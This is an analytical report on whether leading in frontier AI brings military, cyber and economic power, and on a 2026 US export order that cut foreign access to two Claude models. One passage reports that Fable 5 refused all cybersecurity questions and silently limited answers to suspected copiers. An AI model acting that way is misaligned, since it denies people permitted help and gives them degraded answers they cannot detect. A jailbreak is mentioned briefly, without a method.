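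Zero Energy had no security team to notice the intrusion, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC also thought the latest models could perhaps get into some British company networks, and expected open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027. A government that had such a model to itself until then would have a considerable advantage in espionage.

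### What attackers have used so far

Most attackers don't seem to need frontier models. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models, or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They exploited familiar weaknesses such as forgotten access keys, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Attackers reportedly used Artex, one of these hacking programs, against the European Commission in October. The FBI says state-sponsored groups use it too.

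Price helps explain this. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but a criminal with thousands of possible victims may prefer 70 cheap attempts on different companies to one good one.

The NCSC's evidence is less informative about what governments can do, because it covers only attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC described the AI-driven ones as noisy and easy to detect, whereas a spy agency with a frontier model would probably pick a few valuable targets and try to stay hidden. Most of the attacks also came before GPT-6.2 Astra. So although a near-frontier model is good enough to use against careless organisations, a frontier model probably adds most against careful ones, which include many of the targets that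 matter to national security.

### Whether early access helps defenders or attackers

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a new model has an 80% chance of finding each one. If attackers get the model first, they can expect to find 80. If the developers get it first and fix 80, attackers who later use the same model will find about 16 of the remaining 20. They will find fewer if the model tends to miss the same flaws every time.

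Those fixes protect only people who install them. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so they could use the 80 published flaws, as well as the 16 they found themselves, against a machine without the updates. Its owner is worse off than if the developers had never had the model.

Developers have fixed flaws quickly. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, in early November, experts hadn't seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The increase that the NCSC reported three weeks later is compatible with this, because the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses.

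Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, still expects AI to help attackers more for now. An attacker's software can check immediately whether a break-in worked, so AI can keep trying without supervision. Defenders don't get a signal that clear, and a bad fix can shut down the business, so a person has to approve each step (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Early access therefore helps companies that write software more than the hospitals and power companies that run it.

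Defence is also a poor way to gain an advantage over China. A safer Firefox protects Chinese users too, and American spies can no longer use the flaws that Anthropic's partners fix. Offence benefits only the attacker, and its effects can outlast a lead in AI, because an intruder in a power company's network may remain there long after the company has fixed the flaw.

### From release to the battlefield

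Armed forces take much longer to adopt a new model than hackers do. Before a model can handle secret information, the Pentagon has to install it on computers cut off from the internet, check its security and connect it to existing military software. Graylin says approval alone can take more than 12 months.

The developer and the government also have to agree on what the model may do, or a country that leads the world in AI can fail to get one of its best models to its own soldiers. American forces used Claude, which was on their secure servers, in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. This led to a dispute over whether Anthropic could restrict how the military used the model, and the Pentagon ended the company's $200 million contract. The Pentagon also tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, but a federal judge blocked the move.

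In June 2026 the US government disclosed in court filings that it had used a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in the war with Iran. Grok ran inside Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for finding targets and planning strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the system had supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. It is unclear how much Grok contributed, because the Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017.

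The model's age is unclear from the disclosure. Graylin's figure of 20 months might refer to an early version of Grok or to another company's model. If the figure is right, American planners were using a model well behind the best Chinese models of the time.

China's army may have an easier time using AI models, because it can download DeepSeek's and run them on its own closed networks without negotiating terms with anyone. Anthropic says the army uses these models to support hacking and coordinate unmanned vehicles. But acquiring a model doesn't show that it works in combat, and China hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

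American forces' lead in AI models equals the time by which Chinese models lag American ones, plus the time China takes to approve a model for military use, minus the time America takes. If the lag is seven months and approval takes 12 months in America and three in China, Chinese forces would be two months ahead. If America also took three months, its forces would have the full seven-month lead. These approval times are illustrative, since China's are unknown, but they show that the Pentagon might gain more from faster approval than from a somewhat larger lead over China.

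### Munitions, drones and training

In the Iran strikes, American forces used about 500 munitions a day. At that rate, a stock of 10,000 would last 20 days. If a model picked targets twice as fast and forces struck them at that pace, the stock would last ten. Better planning can also save munitions. If four missiles could achieve what had taken five, the same stock would cover 25% more targets, but a long war would still require factories to make more.

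Drones depend on factories too. Russia and Ukraine have used them in huge numbers. Enemy jamming often cuts a drone's link to its operator, and a drone that then has to choose its own target needs a model small enough to run on a cheap onboard chip, whereas a frontier model runs on racks of servers in a data centre. Frontier models could still help engineers design drones and write their software, but the army would need to build the drones in quantity and keep replacing them.

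How much a weapon helps an army depends partly on training and doctrine, the army's agreed methods of fighting. Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can achieve, but the political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that the coalition won so easily because it used its technology against badly trained opponents. Iraqi crews often sheltered their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which gave away their positions and didn't stop shells. A better-trained army with the same old tanks would probably have done far more damage. China's soldiers might not make such mistakes, so a similar lead in AI could give the US a smaller advantage.

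### Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons deter an attack as long as enough of them would survive it to do unbearable damage in return. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide sabotage and missile defences. The table shows how well these would have to work against a country with 600 warheads, roughly the number outside experts thought China had in 2025. It treats each warhead's fate as independent of the others'.

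| Destroyed before launch | Shot down in flight | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 30 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 6% |

The third case would need weapons far better than any that exist, and even then the attacker would have almost an even chance of being hit by at least one warhead.

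In reality, the warheads' chances of survival would be linked. A new way to track submarines might expose them all at once, but if the attacker were wrong about where China hides its mobile launchers, dozens could survive together. No government could rehearse the whole attack, and an AI's estimate of the chance of success would depend on the same incomplete intelligence about hidden weapons.

The better argument for Aschenbrenner's side is that a superintelligence might find a weakness nobody has thought of. Mythos Preview found flaws that experts had missed for decades, so a military's confidence in its own systems is weak evidence that they are secure. But the 27-year-old flaw it found was in an operating system whose code is public, while China keeps its launch systems secret and many of its nuclear weapons off any network.

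The defender would also have time to respond. An attacker would have to build thousands of interceptors and sensors, probably in view of Chinese satellites. China could respond with more warheads, more decoys and its own near-frontier models to help hide its launchers. A seven-month lead is much too short to build that many interceptors and sensors unless AI speeds up factories as well as research.

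An AI lead could still matter between nuclear powers, because nuclear weapons don't deter everything. America and China have spied on each other's computer networks for decades without either threatening a nuclear strike in response, and a better model would help with this spying almost immediately.

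## What a better model adds to economic power

A country can gain from AI in two ways. Its companies can sell models and keep the profits, or its firms and public services can use models to get more done. The two gains often go to different countries. When a Brazilian law firm pays Anthropic for Claude, America gets the fee and Brazil gets the faster legal work. Only selling clearly requires a country to have a leading model of its own.

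### What the labs earn

In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about ten times as much from AI as the main Chinese developers combined. The table shows annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve). The American figures come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The Chinese figures are mostly Rhodium Group estimates from China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), and are shown as ranges where other reports differ.

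| Company | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.6–1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion |

Annualised figures overstate what fast-growing companies have earned so far. According to Osawa's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*, Z.ai's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was only $142 million, because much of its growth came in the summer. The American figures aren't quite comparable with each other either, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

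Even $105 billion is only about a third of 1% of American GDP, and the companies spend more than they earn. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for compute. It also counted $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges and pay in shares, its margin was 15%, down from 19%.

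OpenAI is losing far more. Its revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts its operating loss at $10.9 billion. In October it told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier.

These losses don't make America poorer by the same amount, since much of the money goes to American chip designers, engineers and builders. But investors are covering the losses in the hope of large profits later. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can probably afford this if its sales keep growing quickly, but it can't if cheaper models take its customers.

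Chinese developers spend less but have thinner margins. ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarizes Rhodium's findings, reports estimated gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of about 65% for Anthropic, 45% for DeepSeek, 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax. MiniMax spent two and a half times its revenue on research in the first half of the year.

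### How the price gap has changed

A standard task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the most expensive Claude models, according to Rhodium figures in Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵* (2026). That makes the Claude models four to 100 times as expensive. But few people need those Claude models for ordinary work.

The price gap is smaller between models of more similar ability. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.1 with Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.1 is about 70% cheaper for text it writes and about 50% cheaper for text it reads. Even these prices can be misleading, because a coding agent reads the same files repeatedly, and developers charge much less for text the model has recently processed. By December, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.4 cost more per task than GPT-6.2 Sol.

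Prices have been rising in China and falling in America. Z.ai's average price doubled during 2026 while customers' use of its models rose more than 40-fold, and DeepSeek made some products three to 12 times as expensive without an obvious drop in use (Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026)). Z.ai had also released better models, so its customers were probably paying for more capable models, much as Anthropic's do. In America, OpenAI made "aggressive price cuts" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)). Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, equal to about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

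### Whether customers switch

Developers can easily switch models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models from a single account, and they switch hosts even more readily when the model stays the same. Z.ai put its GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter on 26 August at half price and published the weights. By the next day 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by 15 September 26 were, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai. In 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, although total use rose by 17%. Zhang summarises these figures, from an Epoch AI study, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*.

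An open-weight model can spread widely and still earn its developer little. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. American cloud companies can also make money from Chinese models. Moonshot is trying to get a share of such revenue from Kimi K3. Its licence requires any company that sells access to models and earns over $20 million a year to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from their K3 services. It isn't clear that courts would enforce such a licence, because the law on who owns a model's weights is unsettled.

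Businesses haven't yet left the American labs in large numbers. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that 6.1% of its customers who paid for AI in July were paying for platforms that serve open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, 2026). These figures count businesses, not how much they spend, and the platforms serve American open-weight models too. The figures also leave out businesses that run downloaded models on their own machines.

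Customers seem to move between American labs. Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic* describes Anthropic's $65 billion revenue figure as July's revenue multiplied by twelve. If that's right, Anthropic's sales in August and September averaged only about 7% more than in July, while OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by nearly half. Having the best model last spring evidently didn't lock in Anthropic's customers. But the revenue stays in America as long as they switch to another American company.

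### What usage shares leave out

Chinese models already lead on one popular measure, the share of tokens processed on OpenRouter. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that their share rose from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than half. Bloomberg figures cited by Evli show a rise from about 20% to 48% over roughly the same year. The two sources are fairly close for 2026 but far apart for 2025, so the Chinese share grew about 25-fold by Sacra's figures and less than threefold by Bloomberg's.

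Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* puts the share as high as 61%, but warns that OpenRouter handles far less traffic than apps such as ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. OpenRouter's data also leaves out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. More than half of its tokens are for programming, according to Dataconomy, so its users aren't typical. Shares can also change quickly. Gul notes that Xiaomi, best known for phones, went from releasing its first models to nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens within 12 months.

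A country's share of tokens also differs from its share of spending, because models charge different prices. In an earlier study of OpenRouter that Liao cites, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, if Chinese models were all open and American ones all closed, a 61% share of tokens would be only about 16% of spending. Chinese prices have since risen, so the actual share of spending may be higher.

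Download counts, such as the 700 million for Alibaba's models, are even harder to interpret, because a company might use a single download to serve millions of people, while a student might download a model and never run it.

### What users gain

AI could add much more to national income through the firms that use it than through those that sell it. By Narayanan's figures, Americans used AI for 0.5–3.5% of their working hours in 2025. If it made them 30% more productive during those hours, American output would rise by 0.15% to 1%, or about $50 billion to $330 billion a year. That ranges from about half of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn to three times as much.

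JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) found that productivity gains large enough to justify the investment had yet to appear in the economy as a whole. Smaller gains could have gone undetected, because a gain of less than 1% spread over several years is hard to distinguish from everything else that changes in an economy.

Studies of particular jobs give clearer results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Their paper, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), reports that agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour, and that newer and less skilled agents gained most. The assistant used a version of GPT-3, which was several years out of date by the time the paper appeared in a journal.

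METR's 2025 trial of programmers had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had made them faster. Their tools included some of the best models of early 2025, but these weren't good enough for that work. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about programming in late 2026. But it shows that customer support could benefit from an old model at a time when expert programmers needed a better one than anybody had.

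The available figures for China are mostly user counts. Zhang gives Doubao about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Tongyi 170 million and DeepSeek's app 130 million. Few users pay, which is also true outside China. About 6% of users paid for MiniMax's apps in 2025, and about 5% paid for ChatGPT. These figures don't show how many people use AI at work or what they gain from it, so they can't establish that China is using AI more widely than America, though it may well be.

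Wider use of AI could eventually outweigh a lead in models. Suppose America's models are seven months ahead, but American firms use AI only 80% as much as Chinese firms do, and the gains from AI grow steadily. China's total gain would overtake America's after 35 months, whatever the rate of growth, because seven months is 20% of 35. With the 24-month lead Anthropic hopes for, it would take ten years.

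If the gains doubled every year instead, China would never overtake America. A country seven months behind would have about 67% of the gains the newest models make possible, less than the 80% America gets despite using them less widely. So even in ordinary economic competition, the value of a short lead depends on whether AI's contribution grows steadily or accelerates.

### When a near-frontier model is good enough

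A better model is worth its higher price to a firm if the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the difference. Suppose a near-frontier model does a task for 30 cents and fails 10% of the time, while a frontier model charges $3 and fails 5% of the time. Paying the extra $2.70 on 20 tasks prevents one failure on average, so each failure avoided costs $54. That is far too much to pay to avoid a clumsy email that someone can fix in a minute, but worth paying to avoid a software bug that would take a programmer all afternoon to fix.

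A cheaper model is therefore the better choice for most routine office work. An office worker might notice little difference between this month's best model and one from last winter. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that models good enough for many routine tasks can cost as little as one-fiftieth as much as frontier models. The customer-support study also supports using cheaper models for this kind of work.

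Factory machinery often has to react within a few milliseconds and keep running when the internet connection fails. As with drones, a small model on site suits this better than a frontier model in a distant data centre. Z.ai or Alibaba could supply the small model, which the factory's owner could adapt to its own machines and data. The frontier model is more useful to the engineers who design the production line.

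Software engineering gives the clearest evidence of a premium for the newest models. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed an important threshold with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue also jumped after it released ChatGPT, from about $28 million in 2022 to a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. That example is less clear because ChatGPT was also much easier to use, and its model was not very different from one developers could already buy.

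Liao argues that customers pay closed developers a premium for stability and for someone to hold responsible if things go wrong, as well as for ability. But they don't pay it for all programming. OpenRouter's chief operating officer told Dataconomy that American firms use Chinese open-weight models heavily in their agents. A sensible firm might use a frontier model for the difficult parts of a project and one that costs a tenth as much for the routine parts. Chinese models are still well behind on realistic software engineering, so paying more for a better model is worthwhile for plenty of work.

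The gap between the best models and cheaper ones is wider still in scientific research, where a low price hardly matters if the model can't do the work. The economic gain is harder to trace, however, because a new drug takes years of trials no matter how quickly a model suggests it, and the company that eventually profits may be in another country. The newest model probably matters most in research, but so far its advantage has appeared in test scores and not in national income.

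### Electricity, robots, people and capital

AI models need power stations and data centres, and turning their answers into goods takes engineers and machines. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and JPMorganChase expects China's energy advantage to grow. Plentiful electricity makes the inefficiency of Huawei's chips easier to tolerate, but for now China's data centres lack chips more than power.

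China's advantage in robots is even larger. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, or 54% of the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. China would need more robots anyway because it makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, so these figures aren't evidence that Chinese factories use advanced AI. But Chinese firms do gain engineers who know how to install robots, and many places to try new AI models as these become able to control machines.

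Chinese AI companies seem to be preparing for this. A RAND study of 1,181 AI developers, reproduced by Zhou (2026) in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, found that American developers concentrate more on software, healthcare and scientific research, and Chinese ones more on robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy. Only about a fifth in each country build general-purpose models. RAND counted AI developers, though, and a country with many robotics start-ups may not have many factories that use their products.

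It is less clear which country has the better workforce for AI. JPMorganChase says China has many skilled AI engineers, while Ding thinks America has more people with the software skills to spread AI through ordinary firms. Both could be right, since training a model takes different skills from connecting one to a hospital's records. America also employs many of China's best researchers, which helps it most in building frontier models.

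America is far ahead of China in capital for AI. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion on American data centres. Rhodium attributes the gap partly to a lack of chips and partly to a lack of money. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over after investment in 2025, but were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. Rhodium expects any extra state money to go mainly to chipmakers, not to the labs that train frontier models.

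American companies are using up their cash too. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together had $191 billion left after investment in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, when they also raised a net $163 billion in debt. America can therefore outspend China about six to one only while lenders and shareholders expect frontier AI to be profitable. If they change their minds, the data centres will remain and many firms will be able to rent them cheaply, but the labs may struggle to pay for the next generation of models.

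## What happens to countries without a frontier model

Nearly every country lacks a frontier model, and if leading on frontier models decides national power, nothing can make up for that. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of the most capable models. Other governments had 19 days to find out how much they depended on those models.

### The June withdrawal

Four months later, those governments still didn't know the US rules for frontier models. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that Washington now has, in practice, a licensing system for these models. The Trump administration hadn't published the framework behind it, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether a company could share those models with a foreign government.

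According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter from the US government at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter barred every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in America and those working for Anthropic. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was open only to selected organisations. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

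Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor, already known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman mention a broader worry in Washington that military intelligence services in China or Russia might misuse advanced models. The cause remains disputed, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission.

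The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Even a strong case would give foreign users little protection, because courts take far longer than 90 minutes to rule.

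### Who lost access, and what it cost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. For governments, losing Mythos was more serious than losing Fable 5, because they wanted Mythos for cyber defence. Anthropic had chosen who could use Mythos, and by June it had given the earlier Mythos Preview to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

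The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among those that lost access without notice, along with NATO and European governments, companies and research institutions. But ENISA had only just negotiated access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and may not have started using it.

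No good public estimate exists of the harm the withdrawal did, but most firms probably lost little. Few could have built anything important on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Security teams had more to lose, since a flaw they would have found on 13 June might have gone unfixed until July. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports on an open letter in which more than 170 technology executives complained that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools.

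For two weeks Americans were no better off than foreigners. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners", and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. So some American organisations had a frontier model for about four days while their foreign counterparts didn't. It is unclear how many foreign organisations later got Mythos 5 back, because Anthropic still limited it to approved users.

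The export order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 hurt Americans because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. If companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could last much longer. Another order remains possible. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick bases the decision to lift the restrictions on the risks "now presented" by the two models, and doesn't give up the power to control others.

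Switching to another American company wouldn't have been a safe alternative. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A foreign bank with contracts at both companies would still have depended on the US government for access.

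### How governments responded

Britain asked for an exemption from the US block on AI models and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reports. The EU negotiated with the White House to regain access to an American company's product. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in APA's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington did to its allies what one of its own memos says no vendor should be able to do to the United States.

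G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, Newsday (2026) reports. He also threatened not to buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for broad access. Canada's Mark Carney was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be making a mistake if they didn't "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)).

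G7 leaders also discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Such a scheme would make access more predictable for the countries included, and would also formalise Washington's power to choose them.

The episode is good evidence that leading in frontier models brings influence, since it left close allies asking for favours. But the United States may lose some of that influence each time it uses it. War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable cutoffs push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. That is plausible, though customers showed no obvious rush to leave. DW put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $47 billion a year in mid-June, and by July it had reached $65 billion. Those totals could hide some foreign losses,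 and a government that decides to diversify may take years to do so.

### Buying, downloading, training or specialising

Buying access needs almost no investment, because customers pay for what they use, but the developer or its government can cut them off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that running American services in French data centres wouldn't remove this risk, though it might help France negotiate. The council cites Adobe, which suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 to comply with an American order. Customers also depend on the developer's own rules. Ferren notes that before the June order, Fable 5 was already refusing all questions about cybersecurity and silently limiting its answers to users who seemed to be trying to copy it.

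Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model that a country has downloaded and runs on its own machines. The country still has to pay for chips, electricity, and engineers who can keep the model secure. It also has to accept that the model will be some months behind the frontier and may have hidden flaws its engineers can't find. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and Chinese labs could stop publishing them. But the country's existing copy would still work, so it would have months to find another supplier, whereas Anthropic's customers had no warning.

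Most governments cannot afford to train a frontier model. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $17.6 billion for the quarter, or $70 billion a year. Much of that pays for serving customers, but a national lab spending a tenth as much would still have one of the largest research budgets in its country. Near-frontier models cost far less. Moonshot built Kimi K3 when its annualised revenue was about $1 billion, although it also had investors' money and, if Anthropic is right, help from distillation.

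Most countries would also need American chips. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic institute ifo, wrote in a research note quoted by DW that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. A country that trained its own model on Nvidia's chips would still depend on Washington, but less immediately, because the chips it already had would keep working if deliveries stopped.

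The French council wants Europe to do frontier research anyway, for security, skills and competitiveness. But it concedes in a footnote that the most advanced models "do not necessarily yield significant productivity gains at this stage". If that's right, security is a much better reason than growth to build a European frontier model.

Finally, a country can make something that AI developers elsewhere need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The German Marshall Fund argues that export controls on frontier AI can't work without such countries. This business is profitable, unlike most national models, but withholding supplies would put pressure on other countries only slowly. If ASML stopped shipping machines, American data centres could run for years on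 the chips they have. The Netherlands and South Korea also lost access to Fable 5 in June, along with everybody else.

### Five countries

Most governments combine these approaches. The sums below cover different periods, and some are private money, so they are a better guide to what each country is attempting than to which one spends the most.

| Country | Main approach | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
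| Britain | Testing other countries' models | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | Early access to some frontier models |
| France | Backing a national developer, Mistral | €109 billion of mostly private pledges in 2025, largely for data centres | Useful models behind the frontier |
| South Korea | National models and memory chips | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) proposed for AI in 2026 | Several national models and a large chip industry |
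| India | Subsidised compute and models for Indian languages | 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years | A 105-billion-parameter model from the start-up Sarvam |
| United Arab Emirates | Hosting American data centres | A planned five-gigawatt campus | Very wide use of AI |

Britain has invested in understanding frontier models but has not built one. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, and few governments are likely to know more about what is coming. But this expertise didn't get Britain an exemption in June, which shows that testing a model early doesn't guarantee access to it.

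According to The Next Web, France's Mistral is the EU's only serious contender at the frontier. ASML, Europe's strongest chip-equipment company, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, Europe's best-known AI lab, in 2025. But Mistral's models trail the American ones, so they are useful to France mainly as a fallback that Washington can't switch off. France's domestic intelligence agency is similarly replacing software from the American company Palantir with software from a French firm, ChapsVision. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to continue using its own systems for national security data and American ones for business. That division seems sensible, because a spy agency can tolerate a slightly worse tool more easily than one that a foreign government can turn off.

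South Korea has asked teams of companies to build models at least 95% as good as the world's best, and gives them chips to do it. In January 2026 it eliminated two of the five teams. One was led by Naver, the country's biggest internet company, which failed the test of independence because it had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Requiring independence makes sense as a way to learn how to build every part of a model, but less sense as protection against a cutoff, since Alibaba couldn't take back weights that Naver had already downloaded. After the June order, *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), a South Korean report, described American allies as realising that they urgently needed their own AI.

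India's programme averages about $240 million a year, which Anthropic spends in less than two days. Sarvam's largest model has about a twenty-seventh as many parameters as Kimi K3. The model could still help people who speak languages that foreign developers neglect, but it isn't competing for the frontier. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reports that the shutdown revived calls for sovereign AI in India. But at this level of spending, India will depend on foreign frontier models for a long time.

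The United Arab Emirates has trained its own models, but it is relying more on providing land, money and electricity for American computing. Because Washington controls the supply of chips, the UAE has chosen to become valuable to the United States rather than independent of it. It has also been unusually quick to adopt AI. Microsoft estimated that 64% of its working-age population used AI in late 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. A country without a frontier model can apparently spread AI faster than the country that makes most of them, though the estimate counts users and doesn't measure what they gained.

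### Owning a model, having access and using it well

Owning a frontier model, having secure access to one and being able to use it well are different things, though arguments for "sovereign AI" often treat them as a single need. American companies own the frontier models, yet Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June, and the Pentagon had earlier fallen out with Anthropic over how it could use Claude. The United Arab Emirates uses AI widely without owning a frontier model or having guaranteed access to one.

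For economic power, the evidence points mostly to use. Ding's history supports this, as does the study in which customer-support workers gained from an old model. Access matters too, but only an illustrative calculation can show how much, since nobody has measured it. Suppose AI adds 1%, or $30 billion a year, to a $3 trillion economy, and an open-weight model can provide 80% of the benefit when American ones are unavailable. The cost of losing American models would then be:

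| Length of cutoff | With an open-weight fallback | With no fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | $0.3 billion | $1.6 billion |
| One year | $6 billion | $30 billion |

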